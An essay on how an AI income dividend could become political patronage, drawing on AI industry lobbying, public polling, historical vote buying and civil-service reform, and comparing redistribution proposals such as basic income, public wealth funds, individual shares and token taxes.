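Some of the strongest opponents of limits on data centers are construction unions, even though unions have reason to worry about AI. Mills Rodrigo (2026) explains in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that their members need the work. Excluding data centers, private spending on non-residential construction was nearly 8 percent lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. Spending on data centers reached a record $6.5 billion in July. A coalition of 14 construction unions announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March and an agreement in April covering work on a data center campus in Michigan.

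The arrangement looks a little like patronage, because technology companies give contracts to union labor and the unions lobby against moratoriums. But electricians have skills the companies need, so they can bargain as Coca couldn't. They would also want the work even if nobody asked for their political support. The arrangement would become clientelism if companies gave contracts only to unions that lobbied for them. The electricians' bargaining power may also shrink when the building boom ends.

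Unions disagree about whether to oppose data centers. After an official of an electricians' local in Northern Virginia defended them in *The New York Times*, Tyler Turner, president of a union for office and professional employees, argued that labor should unite against building them. The American Federation of Teachers works with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI, and its president says it doesn't support a national moratorium on data centers. Each group's position fits what it stands to gain or lose, though Mills Rodrigo doesn't show that the partnerships caused these positions.

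AI companies' executives and investors have also spent heavily on elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts but can't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 election cycle, according to a count cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Anthropic backs a rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

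The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

This kind of spending can work through fear as well as persuasion. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the strategy as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who favor unwelcome rules, and rewarding allies in both parties. A legislator who sees $8 million spent against a colleague may drop a bill without being threatened. The legislators whom voters rely on for oversight may therefore become more cautious, but the voters themselves don't become clients, since they lose no benefit by supporting Bores.

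The networks had limited success in November. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost, although 2026 was a good year for Democrats overall. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, which suggests the networks knew how unpopular the industry had become.

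### What people think before they depend on AI

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 American adults conducted in late September 2026. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, and 8 percent said too slowly. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

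People are also hostile to data centers. In May, 7 in 10 Americans told Gallup that they opposed an AI data center in their area (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). In November, voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Stanciuc 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

Few of these people receive a noticeable income from AI, so their answers show what the public thinks before it has much AI income to lose. Some resent paying for the industry. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), a Texas organizer says rural voters saw officials close schools while giving billions to data centers. The research group Good Jobs First projects that the state's sales tax exemption for data centers will cost almost $3.3 billion. An AI dividend might remove that grievance and reduce the opposition.

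The AP-NORC poll also didn't ask what people would give up for slower development. A better poll would ask some people about a safety delay that cost them nothing, and others about one that cut their own yearly payment by $240 or $1,200. If support fell as the cost rose, that would suggest shared interest. To test for fear, researchers could survey people who actually depend on a payment, telling some that their answers were anonymous and others that the payer would see them.

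### Would people with a stake demand more control?

Owners often supervise a company more closely than outsiders do, because they lose money if its managers are reckless. In 2021, a small investment fund called Engine No. 1 won three seats on ExxonMobil's board after arguing that the company was neglecting long-term risks to its business. The fund owned about 0.02 percent of the shares but persuaded much larger investors to vote with it. Citizens with a lasting stake in AI could have the same reason to demand tests and investigations, because a household expecting $12,000 a year for life would lose a lot if the payments stopped.

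Shareholders have advantages that people living on a payment might lack. They can vote on directors, and a director who loses can't take away their shares. Someone who receives an AI dividend without owning shares has no vote in the company and may not be able to see its safety records. But owners can want too little oversight. If an AI accident would mostly harm other people, an owner who cared only about money would count the lost profits and ignore most of the damage.

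People in Alaska's oil economy demanded more control over the industry after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound in 1989. The next year, Congress passed a law requiring citizens' councils to monitor the oil industry there and in Cook Inlet. The Prince William Sound council represents fishing communities, Alaska Natives and other local groups, and the company that runs the pipeline has to pay for it. The state still depended on oil, but many of the people demanding control also made a living from fishing, which the spill had damaged.

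That second livelihood gave them a financial reason to want oversight even if it cost the oil industry money. If nearly everyone lived on AI income, few people would have a second livelihood. People would still want to protect themselves and their families from a dangerous system, and that desire might persuade them to accept a smaller payment. It would be less likely to make them speak up if critics could lose the payment altogether.

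## Which rules keep payments from turning into patronage?

The rules for paying an AI dividend determine whether the government's critics could lose it. Politicians in Britain and the United States once rewarded individual voters and withheld help from others. Britain largely ended this practice within a few years, while the United States took most of a century.

### How Britain stopped buying votes

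After Britain's general election of 1880, eighteen members of parliament lost their seats for bribery and other corrupt practices. Parliament responded in 1883 with a law that limited how much candidates could spend and on what, and raised the penalties for bribing voters or "treating" them to food and drink. According to *A ‘revolution’ in electioneering?* (Rix, 2025), candidates' average spending per vote fell from 18 shillings and ninepence in 1880 to four shillings and fivepence in 1885. No election after 1885 led to more than five members being unseated.

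Bribing voters through hired agents was expensive, and candidates didn't trust the agents. *Catalyst or Cause?* (Camp, Dixit and Stokes, 2014) explains why candidates kept hiring them. In its model, both parties can be worse off with agents, but neither can safely give them up unless the other does too.

In a simple example, two candidates have equal chances of winning a seat worth 300 to each. If both spend 100 on agents, their efforts cancel out and each can expect to gain 50. If neither hires agents, each can expect 150. But a candidate who hires agents when the other doesn't wins the seat and gains 200, while the other gets nothing, so both hire them. A law that punishes hiring agents lets both candidates stop together, which is why Camp and colleagues call legislation a "credibility device".

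Parliament had passed weaker laws against bribery for decades. Stokes, Dunning and colleagues (2013), in *What Killed Vote Buying in Britain and the United States?*, argue that party leaders accepted an effective law only when bribery had become poor value for money. An agent could keep track of only so many voters, so bribing a larger electorate cost proportionally more, while a newspaper could carry a party's programme to thousands more readers at little extra cost. Voters had also become richer, and since 1872 they had voted in secret.

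Politicians soon got around the 1883 law by "nursing" their constituencies with gifts to churches, charities and cricket clubs. One complained that he had to help replace every pig, cow or horse that died. Rix also describes pressure groups whose posters and meetings helped candidates without counting towards their spending limits. Similarly, if a law stopped politicians from using an AI dividend to buy support, AI owners could still fund local hospitals or outside campaign groups.

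### Richer voters or better laws?

The United States also passed a civil service law in 1883, but it left more than half of about 200,000 federal jobs open to patronage. City machines, the party organisations that traded jobs and favours for votes, lasted much longer. Jersey City's machine had some 20,000 public workers in a city of 120,000 voters. If each worker brought two other people to the polls, the machine had half the electorate.

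American income per person roughly doubled between the Civil War and 1900, but many voters remained poor, including millions of recent immigrants. Stokes and colleagues think this poverty helps explain why American political machines outlasted vote buying in Britain.

Federal relief at first gave political machines more to offer. Harry Hopkins, who ran relief for President Franklin Roosevelt, drew programme boundaries across county and congressional district lines to keep politicians from controlling the money, but the machines still gained control of much of it. In Chicago, the share of the machine's local organisers who helped people find jobs or welfare rose from a third in 1928 to two-thirds in 1936.

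Over time, the same kinds of programmes made the organisers unnecessary. The political scientists Edward Banfield and James Q. Wilson wrote that to a voter who could count on unemployment pay and a pension, "the precinct captain's hod of coal was a joke." Party workers might likewise help people claim an AI dividend in its early years, then lose that role as the payment becomes routine.

The effects of laws and incomes are hard to separate because both changed over the same decades. *Patronage and Elections in U.S. States* uses the different dates at which states reformed their civil services to separate them better. Parties that controlled patronage jobs were more likely to stay in power, and those that had governed longest used the jobs most effectively. National prosperity can't easily explain this, since it reached reformed and unreformed states alike.

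Bustikova and Corduneanu-Huci, in *Patronage, Trust, and State Capacity*, compare countries and argue that the quality of a state's administration a century ago matters more for clientelism today than wealth does. They measure that quality by early efforts to reduce infant deaths. In their account, people whose families have seen officials do their jobs well expect them to do so again, and so need a politician's favour less.

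Laws helped in their own right, although Britain passed its laws only once voters had become harder to bribe. An AI dividend could make people as rich as those voters, but a politician might be able to stop it, so the law would have to do more to prevent patronage.

### Who defends the rules?

Politicians can ignore a civil service law unless someone punishes them for it. Italian parties regularly evaded the rules on public hiring after the Second World War and filled the bureaucracy with their own people, according to Golden's *Political Patronage, Bureaucracy, & Corruption in Postwar Italy*.

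Martin Shefter's *Party and Patronage* (1977), a comparison of Germany, England and Italy, gives the best-known explanation of why some countries resisted patronage. Where an independent bureaucracy existed before most people could vote, parties couldn't use public jobs to build a following and had to compete on policy. Where the vote came first, parties often took over the state. The difference depended on a "constituency for universalism", Shefter's term for people who benefit from general rules and will fight a politician who breaks them.

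Prussia had a constituency that defended merit-based appointments. It opened its bureaucracy to the middle classes after Napoleon defeated it in 1806, and The American Interest's *Good Government, Bad Government* (2014) describes how supporters of the merit system later forced politicians to abandon attempts to install political appointees. In Italy and Greece, elected politicians gained control of the state before reformers did, as Persuasion's *Valuing the Deep State Part III* explains, and the resulting clientelism was hard to reverse.

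Whether a country builds its bureaucracy before or after it holds free elections doesn't fully explain how much patronage it has. Poland, Slovakia and the Czech Republic all held free elections after 1989, before they had rebuilt their communist-era administrations. Between 1993 and 2000, the number of central government officials grew by 71 percent in Slovakia, 55 percent in Poland and 16 percent in the Czech Republic. O'Dwyer (2004), in *Runaway State Building*, attributes the difference to party competition. Slovakia had a dominant party and Poland had many unstable ones, while Czech voters could choose between a coherent government and a credible opposition. An opposition that expects to win has its own reason to object when the government fills offices with supporters.

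A public agency that paid an AI dividend would need the same kinds of defenders, which might include its staff, opposition parties, and recipients who saw a neighbour lose payments unfairly and realized it could happen to them. But the agency could also become too independent. In Prussia, elected leaders eventually couldn't control the military part of the bureaucracy. Officials who controlled everyone's income and answered to nobody could become patrons themselves.

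Fear of patronage can also keep a government from helping people at all. Late in the nineteenth century, the United States expanded Civil War pensions until they served as old-age pensions for many Americans, but it failed to replace them with a modern system as the veterans died. *Why Not Equal Protection?* contrasts this with Britain, which had a strong civil service, had already overcome patronage, and had leaders willing to spend on pensions. American reformers had reason to worry that party politicians would control any new programme.

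### Why a promise made under threat may not last

Suppose workers who fear losing their jobs to AI call a general strike, and the government and AI owners end it by promising everyone a dividend for life. Ten years later, machines do the workers' jobs, so the workers can no longer enforce the promise by striking. The government and AI owners might then have little reason to keep paying.

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that a rich elite that fears revolution can offer to share its money, but everyone knows the elite will be tempted to stop once the unrest passes. Citizens therefore demand the vote, which lets them set taxes even after the unrest ends. The elite may agree because a promise of money alone wouldn't prevent the revolution.

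A simplified version shows when a promise is enough. Suppose the elite pays T a year, but only in years when citizens can threaten it. They can do so this year, and they have a chance q of being able to in any later year. If they value each year at a fraction d of the year before, the promise is worth

T + q × dT / (1 − d).

If T is 10 and d is 0.8, this comes to 10 + 40q. The promise is worth 40 to people who can make trouble in three years out of four, and 14 to people who can do so in one year out of ten. A payment certain to continue would be worth 50. If citizens think a revolution is worth 30, the elite can buy off the first group with promises but has to offer the second group something more lasting.

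Workers facing full automation would be worse off than either group, because q would eventually fall to zero. A promise of a dividend for life would then be worth little more than the payments they received while they could still strike. Argentina's unions made a similar mistake when they helped Peronist reformers gain power without getting their share of candidacies in writing.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, apply this reasoning to taxes. They also fear that AI revenue will create rentier states, and urge governments to tax automation before that happens. But political parties have a reason to delay. In Huber and Ting's model (*Civil Service and Patronage in Bureaucracies*, 2015), a good bureaucracy takes time to build, and each party would rather the other paid the initial cost.

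An early law isn't guaranteed to last either. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the elite can later overthrow democracy in a coup, and a government with automated police might need fewer people's help to do it. But an institution that has existed for twenty years is harder to remove than a promise because it has trained staff, court rulings and millions of recipients. People who already own assets are in a stronger position still, because a government would have to seize those assets to break its word, rather than just stop paying.

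### A checklist

In a simplified form of the earlier enforcement formula, a client complies if

p × s × L ≥ c,

where s is the chance that the patron can cut her off and make it last. As before, p is her chance of being caught, L is what she would then lose, and c is what she gives up by obeying. The table lists seven rules that would interfere with the exchange between patron and client, and ways a determined patron might respond.

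| Rule | What it makes harder for a patron | How a patron might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone qualifies | Choosing who receives the payment | Remove opponents from the register of residents |
| A formula sets the amount | Paying supporters more | Add a special fund for "hardship" and choose who gets it |
| Recipients can appeal, and stay paid until the case ends | Making a punishment last | Appoint friendly judges |
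| Money goes straight to the recipient | Using brokers to watch people and claim credit | Send party workers to help with the forms |
| Politicians can't see who receives what | Matching critics to their payments | Buy similar data, or spread a rumour of having it |
| Several independent bodies pay | Threatening a person's whole income | Get them all to use one blacklist |
| Recipients own the assets | Ending the income by stopping a payment | Tax the assets, or control something they need to produce income |

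In an earlier example, p was 0.1, L was 40 and c was 2. If every cut-off lasts, the left side is 4, which is more than c, so the client obeys. If appeals reverse three out of four unfair cut-offs before they do any harm, the left side falls to 1 and she votes as she likes. Splitting the payment equally among four independent bodies would also reduce it to 1, because a patron who controlled one of them could withhold only a quarter of the money.

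A person who lived entirely on the dividend would need more protection. In the earlier figures, losing a benefit of 100 a year with nothing to fall back on cost 490. Even with the appeals and the four payers, the left side would be about 3, so the threat would still work. Also keeping payment records away from politicians might stop it from working, if that cut p from 0.1 to 0.05. No single rule in the table seems strong enough for an economy where people have no other income.

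The right to stay paid during an appeal matters because a patron who can cut off payments first may force the client to give in before the case is heard. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the United States Supreme Court ruled that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting them off, because someone with no other income can't wait for one afterwards.

### How current proposals compare

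In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) survey many proposals for sharing AI income. They expect that once AI can do all essential tasks, an ever larger share of income will go to the owners of physical capital such as computing hardware and robots. A lasting reduction in inequality would therefore require spreading the income from that capital. They favour either a universal basic income financed by taxes on capital or universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of the capital itself.

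Taxing capital to fund equal payments and giving everyone an equal share of capital can produce the same income, but they would give a patron very different amounts of power. Suppose capital earns an average of $30,000 a year per person. A 40 percent tax on those earnings, shared equally, would pay everyone $12,000, and so would an equal share of 40 percent of the capital. A study of inequality can reasonably treat the two as similar. But the government could stop a critic's payment by changing an entry in a database, while it would have to take the critic's property to stop the income from capital.

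#### Basic income and public funds

A basic income meets the first two rules on the checklist if the law gives officials no choice about who gets it or how much they get. But most proposals have a single payer, so recipients would depend heavily on courts and secrecy.

A public wealth fund would own shares in companies for the whole country. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes one that could pay its returns directly to citizens. The fund would be harder to abolish than a yearly budget item because it would own assets. But whoever appointed its managers would control its votes at shareholder meetings, and a governing party could use those votes to win favours from the companies. Citizens might be safer if an independent board ran the fund under published rules and had no power to decide who gets paid.

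#### Individual shares

Sam Altman's American Equity Fund comes closest to the cisterns in Brazil, because each citizen would own shares. A ban on selling would stop people from losing their shares when they were short of money. But if officials could grant exceptions, for example to pay for an operation, people would have to ask them for favours. A simpler rule would let everyone spend the dividends but ban selling the shares, without exceptions.

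#### Computing allowances

Altman's universal basic compute would leave people dependent on the company that runs the machines. Growiec and colleagues also discuss state-issued permits for computing hardware and robots. If the state gave these permits to citizens and companies had to rent them, citizens would again have something companies needed. They could withhold their permits together, as workers withhold labor in a strike. However, the permits would have value only while the government stopped companies from operating without them.

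#### Token taxes

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and companies use to measure and bill for AI. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the rate is 10 percent, the AI company pays the government 10 cents. The tax would apply only to final use, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. Cloud companies would check the number of tokens and report the tax owed. If that check failed, they would estimate the tax from average use or inspect the model.

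Countries could collect a token tax where people use AI, even if the company and its computers were abroad. That would give poorer countries some revenue of their own and make them less dependent on the goodwill of a foreign government or company. The tax would not protect citizens from their own government, since it only raises money. Its audit records could also be dangerous if they showed what each person used AI for. Irwin and colleagues say cloud companies should collect the data in a way that preserves privacy, and a tax office would need only the totals.

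#### Worker seats

Worker representatives on company boards could see decisions about AI before they took effect. In October 2025, a report by Senator Bernie Sanders's staff recommended giving workers seats on the boards of large American companies and taxing companies that replace workers with machines. Germany already gives employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 workers in the country, but shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties.

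A company can weaken employee representation on its board by automating jobs. A German firm that cut its domestic workforce from 5,000 to 1,500 would no longer have to give employees half the seats on its supervisory board. For this representation to last, the law would have to transfer those seats to people outside the company as its workforce shrank, perhaps to representatives elected by dividend recipients. Workers have the best chance of winning such a law now, while companies still need them.

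| Proposal | How could one person lose it? | What would protect them most |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | An official stops the payment | An appeal before the cut, and more than one payer |
| Public wealth fund | The fund or a payment agency removes them | Independent managers with no say over who gets paid |
| Individual shares | They sell, or the state takes the shares | Inalienable shares held in their own name |
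| Computing allowance | The company refuses service | The right to use it with any provider |
| Token tax | Depends on how the state spends the money | A law that commits the revenue to equal payments |
| Worker seats | They lose their job | Seats that pass to citizens |

### Cost, repeal and the off switch

Paying each of the 250 million adults in the United States $12,000 a year would cost $3 trillion, or about two-fifths of current federal spending. Paying only the poorest fifth would cost $600 billion. The difference in cost is a strong argument for targeting today, and Bolsa Família shows that a targeted benefit can still weaken patrons if its rules are clear.

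But the saving would shrink as AI took over more work. If nine in ten adults had little other income, excluding the rest would save only a tenth of the money, and officials would have to check everyone's finances to identify whom to exclude. A government could instead pay everyone and recover the money from the rich through taxes. *Sustainable Social Policy*, in The American Prospect, describes research finding that universal benefits tend to survive better in democracies than programmes for the poor, even if they cost more.

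A legislature can also repeal any formula it has passed. Alaska's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the state could pay a smaller dividend than its own formula required. A constitutional rule would be harder to change, but also harder to correct if the formula turned out to be bad.

A small exception can be more useful to a patron than full repeal, because a government risks less by cutting off a few people than by cutting off everyone. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, paid American social security taxes for 19 years and began drawing his pension in 1955. In 1956, the government deported him for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s and stopped his pension under a 1954 law. The Supreme Court upheld the cutoff by five votes to four in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), ruling that he had no property right to the money, even though he had contributed to the system and a formula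 set his pension. The rules for an AI dividend should therefore forbid exceptions based on people's politics or conduct, and ideally this ban would be in a constitution.

The rule that money should go straight to the recipient can let officials cut people off in bulk, a danger already seen in India's payment system. Democracies have used similar powers against protesters. In February 2022, the Canadian government invoked emergency powers against truckers blockading streets and border crossings, and banks froze more than 200 accounts without a court order. The account holders were accused of joining or financing illegal blockades, not of holding the wrong opinions. A federal court ruled that the government had acted unreasonably, but only in January 2024, long after the accounts had been unfrozen and the protest had ended.

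Splitting a dividend among several payers would help only if no single identity number, bank or software company could be used to block every payment. Each payer could keep its own list of recipients and use a different bank, and local offices could be required to pay cash to anyone whose account had stopped working. This would cost more and allow some people to claim twice. A government would be tempted to merge the lists if it wanted to save money or gain clients.
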